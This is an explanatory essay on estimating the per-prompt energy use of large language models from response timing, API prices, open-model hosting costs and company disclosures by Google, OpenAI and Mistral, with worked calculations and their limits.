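*This Is Taking Too Long* timed Mistral-7B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo both locally and through Mistral's API. The researchers ran 100 prompts ten times on each of six Nvidia GPUs (three versions of the A100 and three of the newer H100 and H200) and ten times through the API at different times of day.

Dividing the total time for the prompts by the number of tokens gives these figures:

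| | Mistral-7B | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---|---|
| A100 versions | 8.1–8.8 ms per token | 11.0–12.2 ms |
| H100 and H200 versions | 4.8–5.6 ms | 6.1–7.1 ms |
| Mistral's API, free and paid | 6.5–6.6 ms | 6.6–7.3 ms |

For NeMo, the API's times are close to those of the newer chips. For Mistral-7B, they fall between the two groups but nearer to the H100s. The researchers concluded that the cheaper PCIe version of the H100 was a good stand-in for Mistral's servers. Using its measured power, they estimated that the whole set of prompts took about 100 Wh with Mistral-7B and 204 Wh with NeMo. They acknowledge that similar timing doesn't prove which chips Mistral uses.

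Differing answer lengths weaken the comparison. Mistral-7B wrote about 328,000 tokens for the 100 prompts on the H100s, but only about 111,000 through the API. The API therefore finished in less than half the time of the fastest local GPU, even though it took longer per token. The researchers suggest that hidden system prompts and small differences between model versions caused the difference in length. Dividing the total time by the number of tokens removes most of this effect, but fixed delays still add more time per token to short answers, and each token takes longer to generate as the cache grows in long answers.

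Unknown batching is a more serious limitation. The local GPUs processed eight prompts at a time, and one H100 produced about 197 tokens a second in total, or an average of only 25 per answer. If the researchers sent their API requests one at a time, which the paper doesn't specify, Mistral's servers generated each answer at about 155 tokens a second. The table would then compare the output of a whole batch with the speed of a single answer, and the similar times per token would be weak evidence about the hardware.

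An outsider timing a closed reasoning model may not know how many tokens to divide the response time by, because the API reports the number of hidden tokens but the chat apps don't. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 Pro through personal subscriptions, converts 230,676 seconds of responses into 6.9 million tokens by assuming 30 tokens a second, and calls the result rough.

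Some of the same researchers have since run more varied local tests. In *The Real Cost of Context*, Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026) ran a larger Mistral model, with 119 billion parameters of which 6 billion are active, on two or four GPUs. They varied the batch size from 1 to 16 and the input from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens, then fitted a time formula and an energy formula to each setup. They then looked for the local setup whose timing was most like the API's across all these lengths, called it the *workload equivalent*, and used its energy formula to estimate the API's energy use.

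Matching a whole curve is better than matching one speed, because different setups may slow down differently as inputs grow. But the method can only select a setup that the researchers tested, and they tested none with more than 16 simultaneous requests. It would therefore give a commercial service with a batch of 200 the energy figure for a batch of 16 or fewer.

### Fast settings and efficient settings

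Running time is an imperfect guide to energy use, even on a researcher's own machines. Palladino and colleagues measured both for small open models on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, varying the batch size, the number format and how they split the model across chips. In over 20% of the configurations they tested, the fastest setting was not the most energy-efficient one.

The way a provider splits a model across chips explains much of this. In *tensor parallelism*, several chips share the work of every layer, which speeds up answers but keeps all the chips busy exchanging results. In *pipeline parallelism*, each chip handles its own group of layers and can drop to a lower power state while it waits for the others. For two of the models, pipeline parallelism cut energy use substantially without making answers any faster. For three models, tensor parallelism across two chips gave faster answers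 but used more energy than neighbouring settings. A user who inferred energy use from response times would have ranked these services wrongly.

Palladino and colleagues also tested how well a formula that predicts response time could rank settings by energy. When they multiplied the predicted time by each setting's measured power, they correctly identified the more efficient of two settings for Mistral-7B 96% of the time. When they used one average power figure for all settings, this fell to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider timing a closed model is in a worse position because they have to assume even the average power.

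Across the models and chips in the study, time multiplied by power differed from the measured energy by 24 to 66% on average, after the researchers fitted the formula to 50 measurements. Not knowing the batch size can cause a much larger error, shifting an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

### Idealized runtime

In 2023, Narayanan and colleagues instead wanted to compare the efficiency of models, so they tried to remove the effects of the provider's hardware, software and traffic. Their *idealized runtime* is the time a query would take on a standard system with no other users, in their case Nvidia A100 chips running Nvidia's Megatron software. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark by Stanford researchers, had already used an earlier version of the measure.

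Narayanan and colleagues calculate it as:

runtime = time to process the input + (output tokens − 1) × time per output token

A few test queries were enough to fit both parts, because runtime rose almost perfectly linearly with output length. Multiplying the runtime by the number of chips and the power of each gives an idealized energy figure.

They also estimated a *denoised runtime* for each real API by taking the fastest of several trials, which removes most of the delay caused by other users. For OpenAI's models, the idealized time was longer than the denoised runtime in 64% of cases, which would not happen if the standard system were at least as fast as OpenAI's. The 175-billion-parameter davinci model took 0.081 seconds per token on the standard system but 0.030 through OpenAI's API. Davinci had looked like one of the most efficient models by raw speed, but not once every model ran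 on the same system.

The standard system makes comparisons between models fairer, but it is a poor guide to the energy a provider actually uses. Davinci needed eight A100s, each rated at 400 watts, so a 300-token answer would use about 22 Wh. This estimate is so high because it assigns all eight chips to one request, while a commercial provider would share them among many. *Breaking the ICE* (2025) nevertheless bases energy and carbon estimates on idealized runtime.

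The method also requires the model's architecture, although not its trained weights. Narayanan and colleagues therefore left out ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### What timing can bound

Timing gives an upper bound on the energy of an answer if the outsider knows which group of chips produced it, because the answer can't use more energy than the whole group used while generating it. For a five-second answer from an eight-H100 server drawing its full 10.2 kilowatts, the bound is 14 Wh, or 16 Wh with a PUE of 1.12. For a 135-kilowatt GB200 rack over the same five seconds, it is nearly 190 Wh. These bounds exclude idle machines elsewhere, and the true figure is likely far lower.

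The time to first token puts an upper limit on a model's active parameters, because prefill requires a known minimum of arithmetic per parameter. If eight H100s process 10,000 new input tokens in one second, the model can have at most about 400 billion active parameters at 16-bit precision, or 800 billion at 8-bit. The measured time includes network and queueing delays, so the true limit is lower. Prompt caching would invalidate the limit, so Krupp and colleagues started every test prompt with a different random string to prevent it.

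Estimating a model's size brings larger errors than bounding it. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined first-token delays with other data that APIs return and tested the approach on open models of known size. For models with more than three billion parameters, their estimates of the total parameter count were off by about 53% on average, which is accurate enough to tell a 30-billion-parameter model from one with 300 billion.

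Decoding speed limits how much data the chips can read for each token. Eight H100s can read about 26 terabytes a second, so at 60 tokens a second they can read at most 440 gigabytes per token. The weights that the token uses and the user's cache must fit within that amount, so at one byte per parameter the model can have at most 440 billion active parameters. A GB200 rack could read 9,600 gigabytes per token at the same speed, about seven times the size of all of Kimi K3's weights at four bits, so the limit rules out very little for a model running on a rack.

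The same limit caps the batch size for an assumed model. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes and each user's cache one gigabyte, the eight H100s could serve no more than 340 users at once at 60 tokens a second each. Each 300-token answer would then use at least 0.03 Wh at a total power draw of 7.1 kilowatts. The result depends heavily on the assumed cache size.

Speculative decoding loosens both limits. With about three accepted tokens per pass, a speed of 60 tokens a second requires 20 passes a second, so the chips could read up to 1,300 gigabytes in each pass. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, so at that speed the timing no longer excludes any model that fits on the server.

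## Prices as evidence of cost and compute

Timing a closed model doesn't show how many requests share the chips, but prices partly avoid this problem. Whether a server handles eight requests at a time or 256, the customers' combined payments must cover its cost unless the provider sells at a loss. A price therefore sets an upper limit on the cost of producing an answer, and anyone who knows the cost of chip time can convert that limit into chip-seconds and energy.

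### From a price to a ceiling

Suppose a provider charges $20 per million output tokens and pays $3 an hour for each chip, including power and the building. Each token brings in $0.00002, which pays for 0.024 seconds of chip time. If the provider doesn't sell below cost, a 500-token answer can take at most 12 chip-seconds. Epoch AI allowed at most 1,500 watts for an H100 and its share of the building's power, so the answer would use at most 5 Wh.

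The same calculation fits in one line:

maximum energy in Wh = dollars paid × watts per chip ÷ dollars per chip-hour

With these numbers a dollar buys at most 500 Wh, and the 500-token answer costs one cent.

The ceiling is usually far above the best estimates. When Epoch AI estimated 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens and an H100 rented for about $2 an hour, so the ceiling for 500 tokens was 3.75 Wh. The older estimate of 3 Wh is also below that ceiling, so GPT-4o's price could not be used to tell which estimate was right. The ceiling is even looser for model size. An H100 running at its maximum 16-bit rate could generate one token from a model with 12 trillion active parameters in 0.024 seconds.

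A price gives no lower limit at all, since a provider may charge a hundred times what an answer costs.

The energy ceiling is more reliable for a whole bill than for the output alone, because a provider can lose money on output tokens and make it up on input tokens. At $4 per million input tokens, a 10,000-token document adds four cents to the one-cent answer and raises the ceiling from 5 to 25 Wh.

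The argument concerns *marginal cost*, the extra spending that one more answer causes. If a provider's chips would otherwise sit idle at night, running them adds only the cost of electricity, so the provider can profitably sell answers at prices too low to cover the cost of the chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, one cent buys 100 Wh, which is 20 times the ceiling above.

### Prices in late 2026

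*GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026) gives OpenAI's list prices on 4 September as $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for the larger GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

The price of a chip-hour is harder to determine. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October H100 price of $2.74 in actual transactions with smaller cloud companies and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. The newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 costs only $1.86 an hour for a very large cloud company that owns its chips.

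The table gives the ceiling for a 500-token answer at each of these rates. It uses 1,500 watts for the H100 and SemiAnalysis's 1,870 watts for the GB200, and assumes a B200 draws as much as a GB200.

| Chip-hour cost | Wh per dollar | At $20 per million tokens | At $40 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, transactions, $2.74 | 547 | 5.5 Wh | 11 Wh |
| H100, advertised, $3.53 | 425 | 4.2 Wh | 8.5 Wh |
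| B200, rented, $9.52 | 196 | 2.0 Wh | 3.9 Wh |
| GB200, owned, $1.86 | 1,005 | 10 Wh | 20 Wh |

For the same answer at the same price, the ceiling ranges from 2 to 10 Wh depending on the cost of chip time. An outsider who wants a reliable limit has to assume the cheapest chip time the provider might have, which here gives 10 Wh. Using high rental prices makes the ceiling too low for a lab that owns its chips or signed a long contract when prices were lower.

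### What hosting prices reveal

Prices are better evidence of cost when many companies sell access to the same model. Anyone with suitable chips can download an open model and sell access to it, so a host that charges far above its costs risks losing customers to a cheaper one. The model's size is also public, so outsiders can estimate the computation it requires and compare that with the price.

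The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, examined such prices from around the start of 2025 in *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025). It averaged input and output prices, assuming three input tokens for every output token. Among models on the host Deep Infra that used all their parameters for every token, a linear fit to parameter count accounted for about 90% of the variation in price (R² = 0.904).

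Even there, models of 70 to 72 billion parameters cost from $0.20 to $0.36 per million tokens. Amazon's prices varied more. It charged $2.86 for Llama 3 70B and $0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B, a newer model of the same size.

The differences between hosts were larger still. The cheapest host charged $0.20 for Llama 3.1 70B and the most expensive $2.90. MIRI suggests many possible reasons, including differences in speed and reliability, existing contracts with big cloud companies, and some hosts serving a compressed version of the model without disclosing it. Some of these affect the cost of serving a token, but others affect only what customers will pay.

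Epoch AI used hosting prices to estimate utilisation, one of the least certain inputs to its GPT-4o calculation. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 billion FLOP per token. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per dollar at $2 an hour. At full utilisation, a million tokens would cost 22 cents. Hosts charged $3.50 on average, about 16 times as much, so if they made no profit, their chips were running at about 6% of the maximum rate. Epoch AI rounded this to "roughly 10%".

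The result depends heavily on which host's price goes into the calculation. The next table applies the same method to the range of prices MIRI found.

| Model | Cheapest host | Median host | Most expensive host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, price per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.70 | $2.90 |
| Implied utilisation | 19% | 6% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, price per million tokens | $0.90 | $3.50 | $9.50 |
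| Implied utilisation | 25% | 6% | 2% |

The most expensive hosts may charge more because they take higher profits, in which case their chips may be as busy as anyone's. The cheapest price is a better guide to what a well-run service can achieve, unless the host is losing money to win customers, which MIRI considers possible. By that reasoning, 10% utilization is too low for a large, efficient provider. Assuming 20 to 25% would cut Epoch's GPT-4o estimate from 0.3 Wh per query to between 0.12 and 0.15 Wh.

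Utilisation in this sense also includes hours when the chips are idle. The host still pays for those hours, but an idle chip draws less power than a busy one, so energy estimates based on utilisation figures derived from prices will tend to be too high.

### Guessing a closed model's size from its price

MIRI also fitted a line to the lowest prices for nine open models. The fitted price was about $0.03 per million tokens, plus $0.02 for every ten billion parameters. Solving for the number of parameters gives the largest model that a company could sell at a given price without losing money. This limit was 2 trillion parameters for GPT-4o and 2.8 trillion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Epoch AI's estimates of 200 and 400 billion are right, the limits are about ten and seven times the actual sizes, which is too high for them to be useful as estimates.

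These limits assume that every parameter is active. MIRI found that three of five mixture-of-experts models cost as much as an ordinary model with a size between their active and total parameter counts. The other two cost more than expected even for an ordinary model of their total size. An outsider therefore can't infer the number of active parameters from a model's price.

In the 2026 conference paper *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti estimate the sizes of closed models. They started from a list of about 276 models, with prices and parameter counts where available, as of April 2026. They fitted a power law, in which price rises with some power of size, to the models whose size is public. Size explained 46% of the variation in input price overall, and between 45% and 58% when they fitted each year separately.

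Some of the resulting estimates, in trillions of parameters, are:

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Estimated size | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.6 | 0.23–12 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74 | 10–530 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11 | 3.5–38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 46 | 14–150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21.00 | 144,560 | 20,302–1,029,328 |

Premoli and colleagues present the last row as a warning about prices outside the range of their data, but the problem also affects other rows. GPT-5.2's estimated size is more than six times that of GPT-5.4, despite its lower price, because GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025 and its estimate uses the 2025 curve instead of the 2026 one.

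Inverting the power law to estimate size from price also magnifies the effect of any markup, because prices in the sample rise more slowly than size. Doubling the price quadruples the estimated size on the 2026 curve and multiplies it by about eight on the 2025 curve. If Anthropic's markup on Opus 4.6 were four times that of the typical open model in the sample, correcting for it would reduce the estimate from 46 trillion parameters to 2.9 trillion. That is well below the bottom of the stated range, which reflects scatter around the curve but not the possibility that closed models are systematically priced higher than open models of the same size.

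Li's test of factual knowledge gave an estimate of 892 billion parameters for the preceding version, Opus 4.5. That test also has large errors, but a fiftyfold gap between adjacent versions is much easier to explain by price markup than by growth in model size.

The correlation between model size and input price rose from 0.38 for models released in 2024 to 0.80 for those released in 2026, which Premoli and colleagues find encouraging. But those correlations come from models whose size is known, most of them open, and their prices may track cost because hosts compete.

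### Whether sellers cover their costs

A model's price is an upper limit on the cost of serving it only if the seller covers that cost, and it is close to the cost only if the seller's margin is small. There is good reason to doubt that margins are small for leading closed models. MIRI estimated that OpenAI's original GPT-4 price was 2 to 18 times marginal cost, depending on whether it measured cost by Microsoft's hosting prices or the cheapest available. MIRI's own guess was 1 to 10 times.

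The leading companies also seem to set prices by watching each other. In early autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, a cut that Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, describes as part of a price war. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists at the same prices. The two companies run different models on partly different chips, so their costs are unlikely to have been identical both before and after the cuts.

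A price cut lowers the upper bound on a model's estimated serving cost, whether or not the actual cost has changed. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 generates tokens up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, so it may well be cheaper to serve, but a company with a comfortable margin might make the same 20% cut just to win customers.

Discounts can tighten the ceiling because they show that a company is willing to sell the same model's output for less. On its September 2026 rate card, Anthropic charged half price for *batch processing*, in which customers agree to wait for their answers. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, cost $25 per million output tokens instead of $50. If Anthropic covers its full costs at $25, the ceiling for Mythos 5.1 is half what the standard price suggests. But a provider can run batch work on chips that would otherwise be idle, so $25 may cover little more than electricity.

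The discount for cached input varies too much between models to reflect compute alone. On Anthropic's pricing page, reading a cached token normally costs 10% as much as processing a new one, but 5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI charged 10% for GPT-6 Astra and 5% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.1 may store its cache more compactly than other models, or Anthropic may be trying to attract customers who run agents, which reread the same text repeatedly.

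Some estimates of agents' energy use rely on the ratio of cache-read prices to new-input prices. Hausfather's used a ratio of 10%, which implies that his cache reads used more than twice as much energy as all the new input. At Fable 5.1's ratio of 2.5%, the estimate would fall to about two-thirds as much energy as the new input.

Fast modes provide another way to estimate the margin. Fable 5.2's fast mode runs up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price, or $80 per million output tokens. In SemiAnalysis' Kimi tests, doubling the speed raised the cost per token more than eightfold. If fast mode raised Anthropic's costs eightfold and $80 still covered them, ordinary tokens would cost at most $10 per million to produce, a quarter of what customers pay. The eightfold figure is a guess for Anthropic, and the increase could be much smaller if the ordinary service already uses small batches or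 if fast mode runs on better hardware.

Subscriptions are the weakest evidence, because the fee is the same however much someone uses. At 500 Wh per dollar, a $20 monthly fee covers at most 10,000 Wh, which is 100 Wh per message for someone who sends 100 messages a month and 3.3 Wh for someone who sends 3,000. Some subscribers also use more compute than their fee covers. The 170 kWh that Hausfather estimated for eight weeks of coding would cost at least $340 in chip time at that rate. A $20 plan would lose money on such a user, and a $200 plan would roughly break even.

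A company's overall profit or loss doesn't show whether it sells answers below cost, because its compute spending covers training and research as well as inference. Anthropic's total compute spending was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Does a cheaper model use less energy?

Prices are more useful when someone only needs to know which of two models uses less energy. Sustainable AI Group reports that, in CLEER's estimates, the cheaper model used more energy in about one comparison in five. Picking the cheaper model would therefore identify the one that uses less energy about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

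The 80% figure is how often prices agree with CLEER's estimates of energy use, since nobody outside the companies has measured the energy itself. Random errors in matching closed models to open ones would make prices disagree with the estimates more often than with true energy use. The figure also depends on which models are compared. Price should be a good guide to energy use when one model costs 20 times as much as the other, and a poor one when they cost nearly the same.

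Price and timing can lead to very different estimates of a model's energy use. GPT-4o mini cost less than a tenth as much as GPT-4o, but Jegham and colleagues estimated from timing that both models used 0.42 Wh for a short prompt. If GPT-4o mini answered slowly because its requests ran in large batches, the batching would also help explain its low price, and the price would be the better guide to its energy use.

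### Tokens that customers pay for but can't see

Reasoning models make it harder to convert price to energy because customers see only part of the output they pay for. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes that OpenAI bills hidden reasoning tokens as output tokens and that Google includes them in the price of a response. In one of the paper's examples, a request used 2,624 reasoning tokens.

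*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's hidden tokens often number more than ten times the tokens in its answer. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, the customer pays for 5,500 tokens. At $20 per million tokens, the bill is 11 cents and the energy ceiling is 55 Wh, compared with 5 Wh if only the answer is counted. Multiplying the list price by the length of the visible answer would therefore give a ceiling that the true energy use could easily exceed.

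Customers cannot verify the number of hidden tokens a provider reports. A provider could overstate the count or pad the reasoning with meaningless text. Overstating the count would inflate energy estimates based on token counts, but the price ceiling would still hold because it depends only on the money paid.

CoIn is a proposed system for checking a provider's count of hidden reasoning tokens without revealing the reasoning. The provider converts the tokens into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, using a model that an independent auditor chooses. The provider then combines the embeddings into a *hash tree*, a structure whose single top value changes if anyone alters an entry, and gives the auditor that value. When a customer asks for an audit, the auditor requests a random sample of entries and checks that they fit the tree. Small neural networks then test whether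 the sampled tokens belong with the surrounding text and whether the passages relate to the final answer.

In tests using reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated token counts. When the provider forged only 10% of the tokens, CoIn detected 40.1%. A customer who audited five such responses would have about a 92% chance of detecting at least one, if the results were independent.

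CoIn works only if the provider agrees to build the trees, and Sun and colleagues describe no way to compel this. It also checks tokens rather than computation, so a provider could have a smaller model write the reasoning and the tokens would still be relevant and correctly counted. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* proposes predicting how long the hidden reasoning should be, which may expose gross overcounting but can't replace an exact count.

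### How quickly a price-based estimate goes out of date

The price of a given level of performance falls so quickly that an estimate based on it can be badly out of date within months. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a price-based ceiling on the energy needed for an answer of a given quality would be 3.6 times too high after half a year.

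Some declines were much steeper. In January 2025, OpenAI released o3-mini, which could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, a 725-fold drop. The rate of decline varies by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

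Energy use has probably fallen less than prices. Smaller models, shorter reasoning and better chips reduce both, but lower margins reduce only the price. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop does not reflect any saving in computation.

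Prices for the best available model, by contrast, have risen. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, $30 for GPT-5.5 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, then $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the cost of chip time is constant, the energy ceiling for 500 tokens from OpenAI's leading model is therefore four times what it was for GPT-4o, while the ceiling for an answer as good as GPT-4o's has fallen steeply.

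## What companies have disclosed about energy per prompt

A provider can calculate its energy use per prompt from its own power meters and prompt counts, without inferring it from prices or response times. Three companies published per-prompt figures in the summer of 2025: OpenAI in June, Mistral in July and Google in August. Only Google explained how it measured the electricity.

### How Google metered Gemini

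Google recorded the average hourly power of the machines running each model behind its Gemini app. It measured the energy used by AI chips, host computers and idle machines separately, then used power usage effectiveness (PUE) to add the energy for cooling and power conversion. It divided the energy by the number of prompts that model received over the same period of at least a day.

Dividing a day's electricity by that day's prompts gives Google the right average whether 8 or 256 requests shared a chip at any moment. Outsiders who time a model can't get a reliable estimate without knowing that number.

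The table gives the results for May 2025 in watt-hours per median text prompt.

| Component | All data centres | Share | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 58% | 0.10 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.24 | | 0.17 |

Google's narrow figure of 0.10 Wh is the chip energy in the last column. The full boundary gives 0.17 Wh for the same data centres. In the company's announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) call the narrow figure "an optimistic scenario at best".

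Even the wide figure is lower than many outside estimates. Google suggests this is because it serves prompts in large batches and the open models that outsiders measure are probably less efficient than its own. The first reason is consistent with the large gap in energy use between batched and unbatched tests of open models. Outsiders can't check the second without knowing more about Gemini.

### The 33-fold fall

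Google also reported that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, a Google white paper (Vahdat, Gomes et al., 2026), gives the May 2024 figure as 7.91 Wh. De Vries's 2023 estimate of 3 Wh for ChatGPT is now widely regarded as too high, but it is less than half of Google's figure for Gemini in May 2024.

Google attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines, which multiply to about 32. The likely causes it lists include mixture-of-experts designs, lower-precision arithmetic, speculative decoding and *distillation*, in which a large model trains a smaller one that takes less compute to run, such as Gemini Flash.

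Some of the fall in Google's median energy per prompt could come from prompts moving between models. The median is the average for whichever model served the middle prompt, so a small shift in usage can change it sharply. Suppose a large model uses 7.91 Wh per prompt and a small one uses 0.24 Wh. If the large model's share of prompts drops from 55% to 45%, the median falls 33-fold, from 7.91 to 0.24 Wh, but the mean only falls from 4.5 to 3.7 Wh.

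The real change was probably less uneven than this, and moving prompts to a smaller model does save energy. But Google didn't publish the mean for either year, so outsiders can't tell how much the average energy per prompt fell.

### Altman's 0.34 Wh

OpenAI's only well-known figure for energy per prompt comes from Altman, who wrote in a June 2025 blog post that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that a query used 0.000085 gallons of water, or about a third of a millilitre. He gave both numbers in a parenthesis and did not explain how they were calculated.

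Mytton notes in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* that Altman didn't define a query or name the model, the period or the energy boundary. Altman also didn't say whether OpenAI had measured the electricity or calculated it.

These omissions could greatly change what the figure means. Jegham and colleagues estimated that the reasoning model o3 used about 17 times as much energy as GPT-4o for a short prompt. If a tenth of queries went to a model like o3 and the overall average was 0.34 Wh, the other queries would average only about 0.13 Wh. If OpenAI counted only the energy used by the AI chips, applying Google's ratio of full to chip-only energy would raise the 0.34 Wh figure to nearly 0.6 Wh.

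Altman's water figure works out at 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour, close to the 1.15 litres that Google's data centres use on site, so he probably left out the water that power stations use.

Google's figure for Gemini is a median and Altman's "average" for ChatGPT is presumably a mean, so the lower Gemini figure doesn't establish that Gemini uses less energy. In Oviedo and colleagues' simulation, the mean was 1.8 times the median. If energy use varied as much across ChatGPT's queries, its median would be about 0.19 Wh, below Google's 0.24 Wh.

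OpenAI doesn't seem to rely on Altman's number. *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), an OpenAI educational page updated in June 2026, instead cites Epoch AI's outside estimate of 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o. It adds that energy benchmarks for models like GPT-4 "aren't yet published". Epoch AI cites Altman's figure as corroboration, so OpenAI and Epoch AI each cite the other's figure, and neither figure is backed by a published measurement.

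### Mistral's life-cycle figures

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents a life-cycle analysis, which includes the impact of manufacturing the hardware. The company worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the results.

Mistral reports that a 400-token response from its assistant, Le Chat, emits the equivalent of 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide, consumes 45 millilitres of water, and depletes metals and minerals equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of antimony.

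Mistral reports totals of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water for Mistral Large 2. It labels these as the footprint of training, but also says they cover 18 months of usage. Willison (2026) complained that the report didn't separate training from inference, but still considered it the best data available.

Mistral gives no figure in watt-hours, and an outsider can't convert its 1.14 grams of emissions into one without knowing how clean the electricity was. At 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the average for the grids that supply Google's data centres, 1.14 grams would correspond to 3.3 Wh. On a grid with 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, it would be 11 Wh. Both figures are too high for those grids because a significant part of the emissions comes from manufacturing the hardware.

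Calculating from model size gives a much lower figure. Mistral Large 2 uses all 123 billion of its parameters for every token, so a 400-token response takes about 98 trillion FLOP. Epoch AI estimated 0.3 Wh for almost the same amount of compute in its GPT-4o calculation. Small batches, long inputs or a large manufacturing share could explain the difference. If Mistral published the electricity used per response, outsiders could at least separate the manufacturing share from the rest.

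| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | "Average query" | 400-token response |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | Not given |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 0.03 g | Not given | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 0.32 mL | 45 mL |
| Model | Several, unnamed | Not given | Presumably Mistral Large 2 |
| Outside review | None | None mentioned | Two consultancies |

### Disclosures since 2025

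Google was still using its May 2025 figure more than a year later. Vahdat and colleagues repeated it in April 2026. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* include no per-prompt number, but the full report repeats the 33-fold fall in energy, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. The same models probably no longer serve most Gemini prompts, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

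Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta don't appear to have published anything comparable. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic promised in February 2026 to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, but that pledge concerns electricity costs, not energy use per prompt.

A California law may produce more data, though not per prompt. Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026) explains that from November 2026 the law requires companies that do business in the state and have over $1 billion in revenue to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions. These emissions come from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. A lab that rents its chips could probably count much of the chips' electricity use under Scope 3.

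### Criticisms of the per-prompt figures

Google's paper has attracted the most criticism, partly because it gives enough detail for others to assess. In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton praises the measurements and accepts the choice of a median, but says Google should also have published percentiles and energy per token. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much energy the heaviest prompts use.

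Google's concern that extreme prompts would distort the mean justifies publishing a median but not withholding the mean. Google already measures total energy and total prompts for every model, so it could calculate the mean by dividing the energy used across all models by the number of prompts.

Google also gives no token counts and doesn't define "prompt" precisely. If the median prompt produced 100 output tokens, 0.24 Wh would be 2.4 Wh per thousand output tokens, compared with 0.24 Wh per thousand if it produced 1,000. Readers therefore can't tell whether Gemini is efficient or its users mostly ask short questions.

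The figure covers only text prompts in the Gemini app, so it excludes image and video generation, the AI answers in Google Search, and use of Gemini through Google's cloud. Nasni Consultants' *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water*, a reposted press article, quotes a Google employee named Goodman as saying that there is little consensus on how to measure even text. Goodman said work to add images, video and deep research was ongoing. That is a fair explanation for starting with text, but a per-prompt figure would be most informative for those other uses.

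The carbon figure depends heavily on the accounting method. Google uses *market-based* accounting, which credits a company for the clean electricity it buys. *Location-based* accounting uses the average emissions of the local grids. For 2024, market-based emissions are 94 grams per kilowatt-hour and location-based emissions are 345.

Google's reported emissions of 0.033 grams per prompt consist of 0.023 grams for electricity and 0.010 grams mostly for making the hardware. With location-based accounting, the total would be about 0.093 grams, and Google's claimed 44-fold fall in carbon would be about 35-fold. Mistral's figure, which already uses location-based accounting, would be about 12 times Google's instead of about 35 times.

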